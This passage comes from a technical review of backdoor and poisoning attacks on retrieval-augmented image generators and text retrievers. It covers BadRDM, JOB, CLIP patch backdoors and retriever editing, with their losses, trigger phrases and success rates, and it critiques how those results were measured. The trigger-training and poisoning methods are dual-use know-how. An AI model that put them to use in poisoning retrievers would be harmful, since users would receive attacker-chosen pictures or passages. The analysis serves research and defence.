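| The caption's own picture | 0.30 | 20.09 | 66.5% | 0.05 | 1.65 | 0.1% |
| Random picture | 0.10 | 2.72 | 9.0% | 0.05 | 1.65 | 0.1% |

The loss for this caption is the negative logarithm of the target's share:

$$-\log\frac{7.39}{7.39+20.09+2.72}\approx 1.41\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\log\frac{1808}{1808+1.65+1.65}\approx 0.002$$

The shares also determine how hard each picture pulls or pushes the caption. The slope of the loss with respect to the cosine is (share − 1)/$\tau$ for the target and share/$\tau$ for a negative. Before poisoning, the slopes are −7.6 for the target, +6.7 for the caption's own picture and +0.9 for the random picture. Most of the push comes from the caption's own picture, which explains why Fang and colleagues include it, because random pictures are already far away and each contributes little. After poisoning,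 the slope for the target is about −0.02, so training hardly moves the caption any further.

A real batch has 96 negatives. If all of them ended with a cosine of 0.05, the loss would still be only 0.08. At a temperature of 1, the same change would reduce the three-picture loss only from 1.10 to 0.69, so widening the gap lowers the loss much more when the temperature is low.

The poisoning loss compares the triggered caption with 96 pictures at a time, but the search compares it with all 20 million in the database. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the planted pictures fill all four places in the search results. Ordinary photographs of the same subject may take some of them, but the generator still receives pictures of the target.

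### Why only the text encoder changes

A contrastive loss depends on the similarity between two embeddings, and training can move either one. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, describe this as a difficulty for attackers. They wanted to corrupt the image encoder, but the model could lower its loss equally well by moving the caption embeddings, or by moving both partway. They therefore paired the poisoned images with many different captions, so that moving the image embeddings was simpler than moving every caption embedding.

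BadRDM avoids the ambiguity by freezing the image encoder. The average of the target images therefore stays fixed, so the attacker calculates it once before training, and only the triggered captions can move towards it.

Fang and colleagues give three reasons for freezing the image encoder: it reduces computation, limits the damage to clean retrieval, and lowers the risk of mode collapse. In mode collapse, an encoder gives almost the same embedding to very different inputs, which makes the retriever useless because every picture matches every prompt about equally well. Even with the image encoder frozen, they saw mode collapse "once or twice" during the project and had to restart training each time. Higher learning rates made it more likely.

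The losses don't seem to encourage collapse. If all similarities were equal, the benign loss would be $\log 96\approx4.56$ and the poisoning loss $\log 97\approx4.57$, both far higher than in successful training. Collapse looks more like a training failure, which fits the remark about learning rates, and an attacker watching the loss would notice it at once. It is harder to judge how much the frozen image encoder helps, because Fang and colleagues give no failure rate for training both encoders, and "once or twice" can't be converted to a rate without the number of runs.

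### Choosing the target images

The attacker controls the output only through the pictures the generator receives, so those pictures need to show the target clearly. Fang and colleagues choose them differently for their two tasks.

In the class task, prompts follow a fixed template such as "An image of a pelican", and the attacker wants triggered prompts to produce some other category. The attacker takes the database pictures of that category, runs them through an image classifier (DenseNet-121) and keeps the four with the lowest entropy:

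$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$. Entropy is low when the classifier is confident. A picture with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for three classes has an entropy of 0.11, and one with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03. A pelican filling the frame would probably be in the low range, and a distant pelican among other birds in the high range.

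Aiming instead at a random batch of pictures from the category, or at the average of all of them, worked less reliably. Fang and colleagues explain this by a lack of representative features. The geometry of averaging suggests a further reason. The loss moves a triggered prompt towards the average of the target images, but the search scores each picture separately. For $m$ embeddings of length 1 that all have the same cosine $c$ with one another, the cosine between any of them and their average is

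$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\,c}{m}}$$

Suppose a triggered prompt's embedding were the average of four target image embeddings. Its cosine with each target would be 0.96 if the four images were very alike ($c=0.9$), but 0.69 if they were varied ($c=0.3$), in which case images the attacker never chose could outrank them. Four typical images of one category are likely to be closer together than four random ones.

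The entropy method selects confident predictions without checking that they are correct, so a picture labelled "menu" that the classifier confidently mistakes for a book cover would qualify. Fang and colleagues judge success in the class task with ResNet-50, an image classifier that sorts pictures into the same ImageNet categories. Some of the advantage of low-entropy targets could therefore come from choosing pictures that are easy for such classifiers to categorise.

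In the text-to-image task, the target is a sentence, such as "Street in the rain." The attacker gives the sentence to Stable Diffusion 1.5 many times and keeps the four images whose features are closest to the sentence's. Fang and colleagues argue that a single matching photograph is too narrow a target, because many different pictures fit the same sentence and using only one would tie the trigger to its accidental details. Four pictures did work better than one. But selecting the closest matches tends to reduce the variety that the argument relies on, so the benefit may come as much from the pictures being typical as from their being diverse.

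### Earlier backdoors in CLIP

Most earlier attacks on contrastive encoders poison the training data and leave the loss unchanged. Carlini and Terzis, who present their work as the first on multimodal models like CLIP, assume an attacker who can add a few captioned pictures to a web-scraped training set. The victim then trains the model normally. To create a backdoor, the attacker puts a small checkerboard patch on various pictures and gives each a caption about the target, such as "basketball". Training pulls each patched picture towards its caption, so the model learns to associate the patch, which all these pictures share, with the target.

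An attacker needs very few poisoned examples. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions, or 0.01%, and the resulting CLIP-style classifier assigned patched pictures to the target class about half the time. Making the model misclassify one particular picture took even fewer examples, as three poisoned pairs succeeded in 40% of attempts with 1,000 possible classes. In a model with the backdoor, two unrelated pictures had a cosine similarity of about 0.78 if both carried the patch, compared with about 0.1 for clean pictures. BadRDM similarly gathers unrelated prompts that share a trigger into one small region of the embedding space.

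An image patch doesn't work as a trigger against an RDM because users type their requests. According to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), most CLIP backdoors use image triggers, and poisoning pictures is generally more practical than poisoning text at web scale. *CleanCLIP* (2023), a defence paper, also plants its test backdoors by altering 1,500 training pictures and, in most cases, replacing their captions. Carlini and Terzis confirmed that the text encoder can also be attacked but, like most earlier work, focused on images.

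Fang and colleagues distinguish BadRDM from later attacks in the same way. They say these attacks mostly try to poison datasets efficiently, by picking better samples or, as in BadCLIP and BadCM, by designing better image triggers. An attacker who owns the retriever can run the training directly and has little need for either. They chose three attacks that allow text triggers as baselines (PoiMM, BadCM and *Rickrolling the Artist*) and gave each the same target images as BadRDM. Their results list *Rickrolling the Artist* as BadT2I, which is normally the name of a different attack. None of the three was built to retrieve images for a generator, so outperforming them is weaker evidence for the new loss than outperforming attacks designed for that task would be.

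*Rickrolling the Artist*, the most closely related attack, moves the embedding of a triggered prompt toward that of another prompt, since a text-to-image generator takes text embeddings as input. BadRDM instead moves it toward the embeddings of chosen images and away from those of the images that match the prompt, because retrieval selects images by how close their embeddings are to the prompt's.

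### Backdoors in text retrievers

The poisoned text retriever mentioned earlier, from *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024; also titled *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers*), had grammar mistakes as its trigger. The researchers added mistakes to both the question and the answering passage in 20% of the training pairs. The pairs remained correct, so a reviewer would have found no wrong answers. Training with the ordinary contrastive loss then made the retriever associate questions that contain mistakes with passages that contain them.

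The attacker also plants passages with mistakes, here 10,000 in a collection of 21 million. At least one planted passage appeared in the top five results for 9% to 52% of questions with mistakes, depending on the dataset, and for at most 1.5% of clean questions. Anyone who writes carelessly can set off this backdoor, whereas somebody normally has to type "ab." on purpose.

Long and colleagues' result on negatives is the most useful one for understanding BadRDM. Developers often improve a retriever with hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the question but don't answer it. On one dataset, using only hard negatives instead of other passages from the batch raised the attack's top-five success rate from 3% to 60%. Batch negatives include other poisoned passages, which the loss pushes away from the poisoned question, and this partly undoes the backdoor. Hard negatives are nearly all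 clean. Removing the poisoned passages from a mixed set of negatives raised success from 10% to 50%, which supports this explanation. Using only hard negatives also made the attack easier to notice, because 14% of clean questions then returned a planted passage.

An attacker who poisons only the data can't choose which negatives the victim uses. BadRDM's attacker writes the loss and draws the negatives from ordinary pictures, so the loss never pushes the trigger away from a target image. This probably helps explain why BadRDM's success rates, above 90% in both tasks, are so much higher than those of the data-only attack. The comparison is loose, though, because the two attacks differ in their data, triggers and definitions of success.

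TrojanRAG (2024), which Fang and colleagues cite as a precedent, is closer to BadRDM in method because it also uses contrastive training to make a text retriever match triggers with planted passages.

### Changing a retriever without a trigger

An attacker can also alter a retriever so that it returns planted material for ordinary questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, presented such an attack, CAREATTACK, in June 2026. The attacker picks a set of questions in advance, for instance "What is the email address for customer support?", and edits the retriever's weights so that planted passages outrank honest ones for those questions. It uses a margin loss:

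$$\ell=\max\big(0,\;\mu-s(p,d_{\text{bad}})+s(p,d_{\text{good}})\big)$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $p$ the question, $d_{\text{bad}}$ a planted passage, $d_{\text{good}}$ a competing unpoisoned passage and $\mu$ the required margin. The loss is zero once the planted passage's similarity to the question exceeds the unpoisoned passage's by at least $\mu$. BadRDM's loss never reaches zero, and it compares the target with a batch of negatives at once.

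The attack changes 1.58% of the weights of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a popular open text retriever. It solves for most of the change directly instead of retraining the model, then makes a smaller correction to restore the original rankings for unrelated questions. Planting 100 questions took about 36 minutes on one graphics card, excluding the correction. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages, the average number of planted passages in the top five rose from 1.87 to 4.84. For unrelated questions, the average number of correct passages in the top five changed by only about 0.02. Because this second figure is an average over all questions, gains on some could hide losses on others.

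Controlling the retriever helped less than the first comparison suggests. An attack that rewrote the planted passages but left the retriever unchanged already put an average of 4.29 of them in the top five. Liu and colleagues reply that passages written to rank highly tend to look unnatural and are easier to filter out. They also object that retriever backdoors usually require poisoned training data, which outsiders may be unable to supply. That objection doesn't apply to BadRDM, whose attacker needs only a downloaded CLIP and a public dataset. Liu and colleagues' claim to be the first to use such editing against retrieval systems is doubtful, since *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) had already edited a text retriever.

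A similar edit could make an image generator retrieve planted pictures for an everyday prompt such as "a photo of a desk", with no odd string for anyone to notice. This may be feasible because CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, like the retrievers that Liu and colleagues edited. But they tested only text retrievers, so extending their result to CLIP is an inference.

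## What the tests of the poisoned retriever found

Fang and colleagues tested BadRDM on the original RDM. The retrieval database was ImageNet's training set for the class task and 20 million OpenImages crops for the text-to-image task. The retriever returned four images for each prompt, and in the main tests the generator received the embeddings of both the prompt and the images. They ran each experiment only once and averaged the results over ten targets per task, with four target images for each target.

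Fang and colleagues measured success differently in the two tasks. For the class task, they put 200 ImageNet categories into the fixed template, added the trigger, and had ResNet-50 classify the resulting pictures. An attack succeeded if ResNet-50 assigned the picture to the target category, such as pelican, tent or lens cap. For the text-to-image task, they added the trigger to captions from COCO and used target sentences such as "A tiger in the forest." They then asked a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, a yes-or-no question about whether each picture matched the target sentence.

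For clean prompts, they calculated FID on 20,000 generated images. They also calculated CLIP-FID, which uses features from CLIP instead of Inception.

| Measure | No attack | PoiMM | *Rickrolling the Artist* | BadCM | BadRDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, class task | 0.3% | 60.7% | 62.1% | 54.1% | 90.9% |
| Clean FID, class task | 20.7 | 19.5 | 21.7 | 19.3 | 19.1 |
| ASR, text-to-image | 0.5% | 67.4% | 51.9% | 68.9% | 96.4% |
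| Clean FID, text-to-image | 22.1 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 24.2 | 21.6 |

BadRDM beat the best adapted baseline by 29 points on the class task and by 28 on the text-to-image task. The judges, ResNet-50 and Qwen2-VL, almost never detected the target in pictures from an unpoisoned system (the "no attack" column), so false positives don't explain the high scores.

CLIP similarity supports the text-to-image result. Triggered pictures had an average similarity of 0.305 to the target sentence, while pictures from an unpoisoned RDM averaged 0.297 to their own prompts. By this measure, the poisoned system's pictures match the attacker's sentence about as well as a clean system's pictures match the user's prompt.

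The corresponding figure for the class task is harder to trust. Triggered pictures scored 0.674 against the name of the target class, twice the 0.336 that the same system's clean pictures scored against their own class names. A successful attack should make the two scores roughly equal. Fang and colleagues probably calculated them differently, so the ASR is more reliable for that task.

### Why clean pictures improved

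BadRDM's clean FID improved after poisoning, though a backdoor might be expected to worsen it slightly. It fell from 20.7 to 19.1 on the class task and from 22.1 to 21.6 on the text-to-image task. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the benign loss, which amounts to ten more passes of ordinary CLIP training. The retriever therefore gets better at matching text with images and gives the generator more relevant pictures.

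Two measurements support this. After poisoning, 5,000 matching text-image pairs were closer together than before, and 5,000 mismatched pairs were further apart. When Fang and colleagues removed the benign loss, text-to-image FID rose to 22.5, slightly worse than with no attack. CLIP-FID changed more. It was 5.5 for the unpoisoned system, 3.7 with the full attack and 6.8 without the benign loss.

The improvement therefore has little to do with the backdoor. PoiMM also lowered FID on both tasks, and *Rickrolling the Artist* had a better text-to-image FID than BadRDM. No test compared the poisoned retriever with a CLIP that had the extra training but no poisoning loss. That comparison would show whether the backdoor reduces quality in a way that the extra training hides.

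It is unclear whether BadRDM's pictures for clean prompts also fit those prompts better than the unpoisoned system's. The main results give BadRDM a text-to-image CLIP similarity of 0.304 on clean prompts, slightly above the unpoisoned system's 0.297, but the appendix gives 0.294, slightly below it, for what appears to be the same model with the same FID.

An unchanged score would have been enough for an attacker. A user who compared the downloaded retriever with OpenAI's on ordinary prompts would see no loss of quality and might well prefer the poisoned one.

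### Which choices affect the success rate

The attack's success rate varied with the choice of target images. On the class task, it succeeded 90.9% of the time with the four lowest-entropy pictures, 84.8% with a random batch from the category and 75.6% with the average of all the category's pictures. Fang and colleagues single out the frilled-necked lizard as a weak class for the random batch and the tray as one for the average. Trays may be difficult because photographs of them vary with whatever is on the tray. On the text-to-image task, the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time with four generated pictures and 82.8% with one picture that matched the sentence.

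These variants also show how much of BadRDM's lead comes from its training method. The baselines used BadRDM's carefully chosen target images, yet on the class task BadRDM beat the best baseline by 23 points even with randomly chosen targets. Choosing the targets carefully added another 6 points. On the text-to-image task, the training method and the choice of targets each contributed about 14 points.

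Most other settings made little difference:

- **Weight of the poisoning loss.** Success stayed high as $\lambda$ varied from 0.01 to 1, a hundredfold range.
- **Number of triggers.** With anything from 1 to 16 triggers in one retriever, ASR stayed above 95% and FID below 21.6. Each extra trigger adds 96 captions to every training step, so 16 triggers need about six times as many captions per step as the usual two.
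- **Number of retrieved pictures.** The attack kept working for *k* = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with small changes in FID that also occur in a clean RDM.
- **Type of retriever.** On the class task, ASR was 91.0% with ALIGN, 91.5% with SigLIP and 91.9% with EVA-CLIP. All three are models that, like CLIP, put text and images in one space.

Fang and colleagues don't explain how they used the RDM with other retrievers. An RDM is trained to use CLIP embeddings and couldn't use another model's embeddings without retraining. Perhaps the other retrievers only chose the pictures and CLIP then encoded them, or perhaps the researchers retrained the RDM. Still, the result suggests that the poisoning loss works on other retrievers of this type.

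### Ordinary phrases as triggers

Besides odd strings such as "ab.", Fang and colleagues tested triggers that users might write by accident. One retriever's triggers were "Van Gogh style" and "Monet style", and another's were "I love" and "We like". ASR was 97.8% for the first retriever and 98.4% for the second, both slightly higher than with the odd strings. FID was about 21.3 for both.

The trigger doesn't always have to come first in the prompt. One of the paper's examples begins "A Van Gogh style train", which puts the trigger after "A", and the system still drew the attacker's target instead of a train.

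These natural triggers make the attack more dangerous to people who have never heard of it, but also easier to discover. Fang and colleagues call them harder to notice, which is true of the prompt, but users will complain if every prompt that starts with "I love" produces an owl on a branch. The reported FID doesn't measure this problem, because COCO captions are plain descriptions that rarely contain such phrases.

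They report no tests of phrases close to the trigger, such as "I really love" or "in the style of Van Gogh". Such phrases would matter to both attackers and defenders, because a backdoor that responds to many variants reaches more users and also spoils more ordinary prompts.

### Which component carries the backdoor

BadRDM changes both the retriever and the database, which gives four combinations to compare. Fang and colleagues measured three of them on the text-to-image task.

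| | Four images added to the database | Clean database |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned retriever | 96.4% | 81.2% |
| Original retriever | Not measured; expected to fail | 0.5% |

Poisoning only the retriever raises the ASR from 0.5% to 81.2%, and adding the four images raises it by another 15 points. The similarity between the output and the target sentence follows the same pattern, rising from 0.142 with no attack to 0.282 with only the retriever poisoned and 0.305 with both.

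Fang and colleagues did not test planted images with a clean retriever, but they argue convincingly that such a retriever has never learned to connect the trigger with the target images. Without that connection, the planted images would appear mostly for users who had asked for something similar, such as a tiger in a forest, and who would have no reason to object to the result.

The class task provides further evidence, although the paper doesn't present it that way. The selection formula takes the four target images for a class from the retrieval database. The paper's pseudocode does insert the target images into the database, but for this task that could only duplicate pictures ImageNet already contains. The 90.9% on the class task is therefore, in effect, another result for a poisoned retriever with a clean database. ImageNet has roughly a thousand photographs of each category, so when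 the retriever places a triggered prompt near the pelican images, there are plenty of them to retrieve.

The test with *k* = 32 supports the same conclusion. Only four planted images exist, so at least 28 of the 32 retrieved images must be ordinary photographs. The attack still works because the photographs retrieved alongside the planted images show similar things.

Fang and colleagues also varied the number of planted images on the text-to-image task:

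| Images added | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% |
| 1 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 91.2% |
| 3 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 96.4% |

The paper concludes that an ASR above 90% requires a poisoning rate of at least one in ten million, which is two images in this database. This matches the table, but the attack already works with no planted images, and adding them improves it. The paper also doesn't state whether the retriever's training target changed along with the number of images. If it did, some of the rise in ASR from one image to four comes from a better training target rather than from having more images to retrieve.

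BadRDM works because the attacker retrains the text encoder, not because four poisoned images among 20 million are enough to take over the system. The retraining uses about 5 million triggered captions for each trigger (ten passes over 500,000). The poisoning rate counts only database entries and omits this retraining, so comparing it with the rates of other attacks is misleading. When Carlini and Terzis poisoned 0.01% of a training set, those examples were the attacker's only influence on the model.

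Planting images in the database may matter more for unusual targets. Roosters, elephants and rainy streets are common in any large photo collection, so the poisoned retriever could find substitutes for the planted pictures. If the attacker wanted a particular company's logo or a private person's face, a clean database might contain nothing suitable, and the attack would depend mostly on the planted images. The experiments didn't test this, because all ten target sentences are generic.

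### From the shifted prompt to the picture

The effect passes through three stages, and Fang and colleagues measured the first two directly.

The trigger first moves the prompt's embedding. Triggered prompts scored on average 0.55 higher in similarity to the target images in the poisoned retriever than in the clean one. This is a very large change, since a picture that matches its prompt typically scores 0.3.

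Fang and colleagues define retrieval success as the share of retrieved pictures that the attacker planted. Poisoning raised this share by 87.5 percentage points, so about three and a half of the four pictures retrieved (*k* = 4) came from the attacker. Fang and colleagues say that the remaining pictures also closely match the target, because the prompt has moved into the target's part of the space. In the class task, triggered prompts for a cat, a dog, a fish and a hen retrieved menus, pelicans, dunlins and frilled-necked lizards. Without the trigger, the same prompts retrieved the animals they named.

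This measure of retrieval success counts only planted files, whatever the pictures show. With a clean database it would be zero by definition, even though 81.2% of the outputs would still show the target. ASR can be higher than retrieval success because an ordinary photograph of a tiger guides the generator towards a tiger just as a planted one does.

In the last stage, the retrieved embeddings enter the generator through cross-attention at each of the sampler's 100 denoising steps. If the embeddings all represent tigers, they contain no information about the desk the user asked for. Fang and colleagues say the disturbance grows from step to step, but give no measurements from inside the generator. The attack can work without this growth, because the generator receives the same misleading information at every step.

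The prompt's embedding also goes to the generator, but it may have done little to counteract the retrieved pictures. If Fang and colleagues used the same embedding for the search and the generator, as the RDM's standard software does, it had already moved close to the target and so conflicted little with the pictures.

As in the text-to-image task, withholding the prompt from the generator hardly changed the ASR on the class task (90.2% instead of 90.9%). A harder test would use the poisoned retriever for the search but give the generator an embedding of the prompt from a clean CLIP, so that the user's intact prompt could counteract the attacker's pictures. Fang and colleagues report no such test, so their results are little evidence about systems that use one encoder for searching and another for reading the prompt.

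### How far the results carry

All the tests use one family of generators, the RDM, which is easy to steer through retrieval because it takes in little besides a few CLIP embeddings. Re-Imagen has a strong text condition and an adjustable balance between text and pictures. Newer systems pass reference images to generators that can already draw almost anything from text alone. BadRDM might work on these systems too, but nobody has shown that it does, and the success rates could be quite different.

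Ten targets per task is also a small sample, and the choice of targets clearly affects the outcome. In an earlier version of the paper, Fang and colleagues ran a separate set of tests with two random targets per task. With no defence in place, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on the class task and 97.4% on text-to-image. The class figure is almost 9 points above the average for ten targets. If those two classes were among the ten, the other eight averaged about 89%. An attacker with one particular target could do better or worse than the average, and the averages don't show how much worse.

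Each experiment ran once, so the results have no error bars. The table for planted images gives some idea of the noise, since three images scored half a point higher than four, and there is no obvious reason why a fourth should lower the score. Differences of about a point, such as those between retrievers or types of trigger, therefore mean very little. The gaps between BadRDM and its baselines, and between a poisoned and a clean retriever, are far too large for this noise to matter.

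The automated judge is a smaller worry. Qwen2-VL rarely judged pictures from the unpoisoned system to match the target, but those pictures had nothing to do with it. Near misses, such as a gun with no table, are harder to judge, and Fang and colleagues report no comparison with human judgements. They asked the model only whether the sentence matched the picture, so it could have counted partial successes as full ones.

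A more serious reason for caution is that an independent test gave much lower figures. The supplement to *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* reports that BadRDM generated the target only 38% to 40% of the time on text-to-image prompts.

The targets were mostly harmless. In their ethics statement, Fang and colleagues warn of violent and pornographic pictures and of racial and gender bias, but only one of the ten target sentences, "A gun on the table.", comes close to any of these. The experiments show that an attacker can choose the subject of a picture. They didn't test whether an RDM would draw the worst of these subjects convincingly, which depends on what its generator has learned and what its database contains.

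## Poisoning the database while the retriever stays clean

JOB works against an unmodified retriever and generator. The attacker adds four pictures of a target to the retrieval database, then searches for a trigger, a short phrase that makes an ordinary CLIP retrieve those pictures when appended to almost any prompt. In BadRDM, by contrast, the attacker picks the trigger first and retrains the encoder to fit it.

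The main tests had 15 targets, all everyday categories such as banana, tiger, volcano and television. The supplement to *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* reports 60 planted pictures in a database of 50,000 and gives their share as less than 0.1%, though it is 0.12%. The error hardly matters, since each target has only four planted pictures (0.008% of the database). The size of the database matters more. If the 50,000 pictures are a fair sample of a collection like the original RDM's 20 million, a planted banana picture in the full collection would compete with 400 times as many ordinary banana pictures.

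### What the search for a phrase rewards

The attacker generates the planted pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5. According to an online summary of *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases*, the prompt is "a photo of" the target, and the attacker keeps the pictures whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the prompt's. These pictures should rank above most photographs of the same thing, because the attacker selected them by the same measure the retriever uses.

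Finding the phrase is harder. The attacker can't see inside the victim's system, and so can't calculate which change of wording would help. JOB uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A small network, the policy, proposes a phrase, the attacker tries it, and a reward scores the result. Training then minimises

$$-R\,\ln P(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that the policy gave to phrase $x$, and $R$ is the phrase's reward. Each step makes a rewarded phrase more likely next time, and a higher reward makes the increase bigger.

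The reward combines retrieval, generation and fluency. For retrieval, it uses the average similarity between the triggered prompt and the planted pictures:

$$R_{\text{ret}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\big(t_{q+x},\,v_i\big)$$

Here $t_{q+x}$ is the text embedding of prompt $q$ with phrase $x$ appended, and $v_1,\dots,v_m$ are the embeddings of the planted pictures. The formula includes no other pictures from the database because the attacker doesn't know what else is there. A phrase can therefore have a high retrieval reward even when ordinary pictures rank above the planted ones. BadRDM's loss is better in this respect because it also pushes the triggered prompt away from ordinary pictures.

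The generation reward is the same kind of average, but it compares the planted pictures with the generated picture. The attacker needs it because the output depends on the prompt as well as the retrieved pictures. Two phrases might retrieve the same four banana pictures, but one might leave the desk prominent in the prompt while the other obscures it. The attacker can detect this difference only by looking at the output.

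The fluency term uses GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) to estimate how probable the whole prompt is as English. Without this term, the search could settle on a string of unrelated words, which no user would type and a simple filter could catch. The term has a weight of only 0.2, which also gave the best retrieval and generation in JOB's tests of weights from 0 to 1. This is odd because requiring good English ought to make the attack less effective. Perhaps CLIP responds more predictably to phrases that resemble captions because it learned from captions that people wrote, but the result may also be noise.

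The phrase has to work when appended to prompts that the attacker hasn't seen. JOB's developers therefore trained it on prompts built from 100 categories and five templates, such as "a photo of a [class]", and tested it on 40 categories. They describe the two sets as strictly separate, but porcupine is in both. Three test categories are also listed twice, though neither mistake could change the results much.

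The JOB supplement shows six of the resulting phrases:

| Target | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Banana | with a casually yellow treat |
| Tiger | with vivid orange black stripes |
| Volcano | centered by a glowing mountain |
| Coral reef | depicting a colorful tropical seascape |
| Zebra | under harsh sunlight revealing patterns |
| Black bear | near deep huge furry forest |

All the triggers have five words, the length that worked best in the range from three to eight. According to the supplement, shorter phrases carry too little information about the target and longer ones bring in irrelevant content. This implies that the trigger works as a description.

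### Knowledge conflict

If a triggered prompt asks for a desk but retrieves pictures of bananas, there is a knowledge conflict between the word and the pictures. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* argues in its abstract that earlier attacks suffer from such conflicts because they manipulate only retrieval or only generation. On this view, an attacker can't control what the system draws just by controlling what it retrieves.

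An RDM has no explicit rule for settling the disagreement, so its learned cross-attention weights decide how much the prompt counts against the pictures.

The JOB paper tests the claim with its own runs of BadRDM and JOB on an RDM, using two samplers (PLMS and DDIM). The target is a category in the class task and one of 20 COCO captions in the text-to-image task.

| Task and sampler | BadRDM, retrieval success | BadRDM, generation success | JOB, retrieval success | JOB, generation success |
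|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, PLMS | 70.5% | 36.5% | 76.5% | 54.1% |
| Class, DDIM | 75.4% | 39.9% | 80.9% | 59.8% |
| Text-to-image, PLMS | 70.1% | 38.2% | 74.2% | 52.6% |
| Text-to-image, DDIM | 70.5% | 40.4% | 78.1% | 57.4% |

The two attacks have fairly similar retrieval success rates but very different generation success rates. The online summary defines generation success as the success rate among prompts for which retrieval succeeded. If that is right, multiplying the two columns gives the share of all triggered prompts that both retrieve the planted pictures and produce the target. For text-to-image, this share is 39% to 45% for JOB and 27% to 28% for BadRDM.

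The best support for the claim comes from a comparison with a third attack, the Corpus Poisoning Attack (CPA), which JOB's developers took from research on text retrieval and adapted to search for trigger phrases. On text-to-image, CPA's retrieval success was within about two points of BadRDM's, but its generation success was 5 points higher with one sampler and 9 points higher with the other. Something besides retrieval must therefore affect the output, probably the wording of the prompt. JOB beat CPA on generation by another 8 to 9 points, though it also retrieved the planted pictures about 5 points more often.

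It is harder to say how much the generation reward contributes. A direct test would run JOB without that reward and change nothing else, but the hyperparameter tests in the supplement vary only the fluency weight, learning rate, phrase length and *k*. Comparing JOB with the baselines doesn't isolate the reward's effect either. BadChain, for example, plants a false reasoning step in the worked examples given to a chatbot. A CLIP prompt has no obvious place for such a step, and the supplement doesn't explain how BadChain was adapted. It still reached about 47% generation success with each sampler, 6 to 11 points below JOB.

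Results from text-answering systems suggest that a modest benefit is realistic. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) optimised poisoned documents for retrieval and generation together, and achieved success rates 5% higher on average than earlier methods, and 25% higher at most. JOB's lead of 6 to 8 points over the better of its rivals on text-to-image is similar in size to that average gain.

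Even in JOB's own tests, the conflict shrinks without going away. Between 40% and 47% of its attempts at generation still failed.

### Why the two papers disagree about BadRDM

Fang and colleagues report that BadRDM produced the target for 96.4% of triggered text-to-image prompts, while JOB's developers report 38% to 40% for BadRDM. Both teams used the RDM, retrieved four pictures per prompt, planted four pictures per target and gave the generator both the prompt and the retrieved pictures, so these choices don't explain the gap of more than 55 points.

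Much of it probably comes from the scoring. With no attack, the system in the JOB tests scored only 62% to 66% accuracy on clean text-to-image prompts. If the same standard applies to triggered prompts, even a perfect attack would score only about that much, because the generator often fails to draw the intended subject. As a share of that maximum, BadRDM's figures become 58% to 65% and JOB's 80% to 93%.

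The CLIP similarities also suggest that the judge was strict. In the JOB tests, BadRDM's triggered pictures had an average similarity of about 0.27 to the target caption, while clean pictures had about 0.28 to their own prompts. Unrelated pictures scored about 0.14 in the tests by Fang and colleagues. If 38% of BadRDM's pictures had fully matched the target and the rest had been unrelated to it, the average would have been about 0.19. Many of the "failures" therefore probably partly matched the target. The calculation is rough, because the two teams may have used different versions of CLIP.

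The targets also differed in difficulty. Fang and colleagues used short, simple sentences, whereas COCO captions often describe several objects and their arrangement, so there are more details that the generator can get wrong and the judge can mark as errors.

Scoring can't explain everything, because BadRDM also did worse at retrieval in the JOB tests. Fang and colleagues found that poisoning raised the planted share of the retrieved pictures by 87.5 percentage points in a database of 20 million. The planted pictures had 400 times fewer competitors in the JOB tests, so they should have done at least as well, but retrieval success was about 70%. The definition of success could explain part of this drop. If a retrieval counts as successful only when all four pictures are planted, an average share of 87.5% is compatible with any success rate from 50% to 87.5%.

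The other likely explanation is that JOB's version of BadRDM was weaker than the original. In JOB's tests, it cut accuracy on clean text-to-image prompts from 65.9% to 53.1% with the PLMS sampler and made the clean pictures less similar to their prompts. Fang and colleagues saw a slight improvement in FID and hardly any change in similarity. A retriever that damages clean results this much was probably not trained the same way.

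JOB's slightly better FID on clean prompts is weak evidence about its trigger. The attacks in the JOB tests that only choose a phrase should all produce about the same pictures for clean prompts, which don't contain the phrase, but their FIDs range from 17.7 to 20.7 with PLMS. Either the attacks planted different pictures or the measurements are very noisy.

Both papers could also be right for a technical reason. BadRDM causes little conflict when the generator receives the prompt through the poisoned encoder. The JOB experiments may have used the poisoned encoder only for the search and a clean CLIP to encode the prompt for the generator. The generator would then have received an unaltered encoding of "desk", which would explain why generation success fell well below retrieval success. This is a guess about the set-up, but if it is correct, the low figure is a useful result about systems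 with two separate encoders.

The smaller database might also have contributed, because it holds fewer ordinary pictures that the retriever could return instead of the planted ones, particularly for a detailed caption.

So the 38% to 40% shouldn't replace the 96.4% as the better estimate. The gap seems more likely to come from a different judge and a different implementation than from a knowledge conflict that Fang and colleagues overlooked, since withholding the prompt from the generator barely changed their result. They have published BadRDM's code, so running it under the JOB tests' scoring would take fairly little work.

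### Whether the phrase is really a trigger

A backdoor must cause behaviour that the system wouldn't show without the attack. This is hard to establish for JOB because most of its phrases describe the target. "With vivid orange black stripes" comes close to describing a tiger, and "a glowing mountain" is a reasonable description of a volcano, so a clean system might well retrieve tigers and volcanoes for prompts containing these phrases.

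Suppose the search gives the following similarities, which are invented but realistic for CLIP:

| Picture | "a photo of desk" | The same with "with a casually yellow treat" |
|---|---|---|
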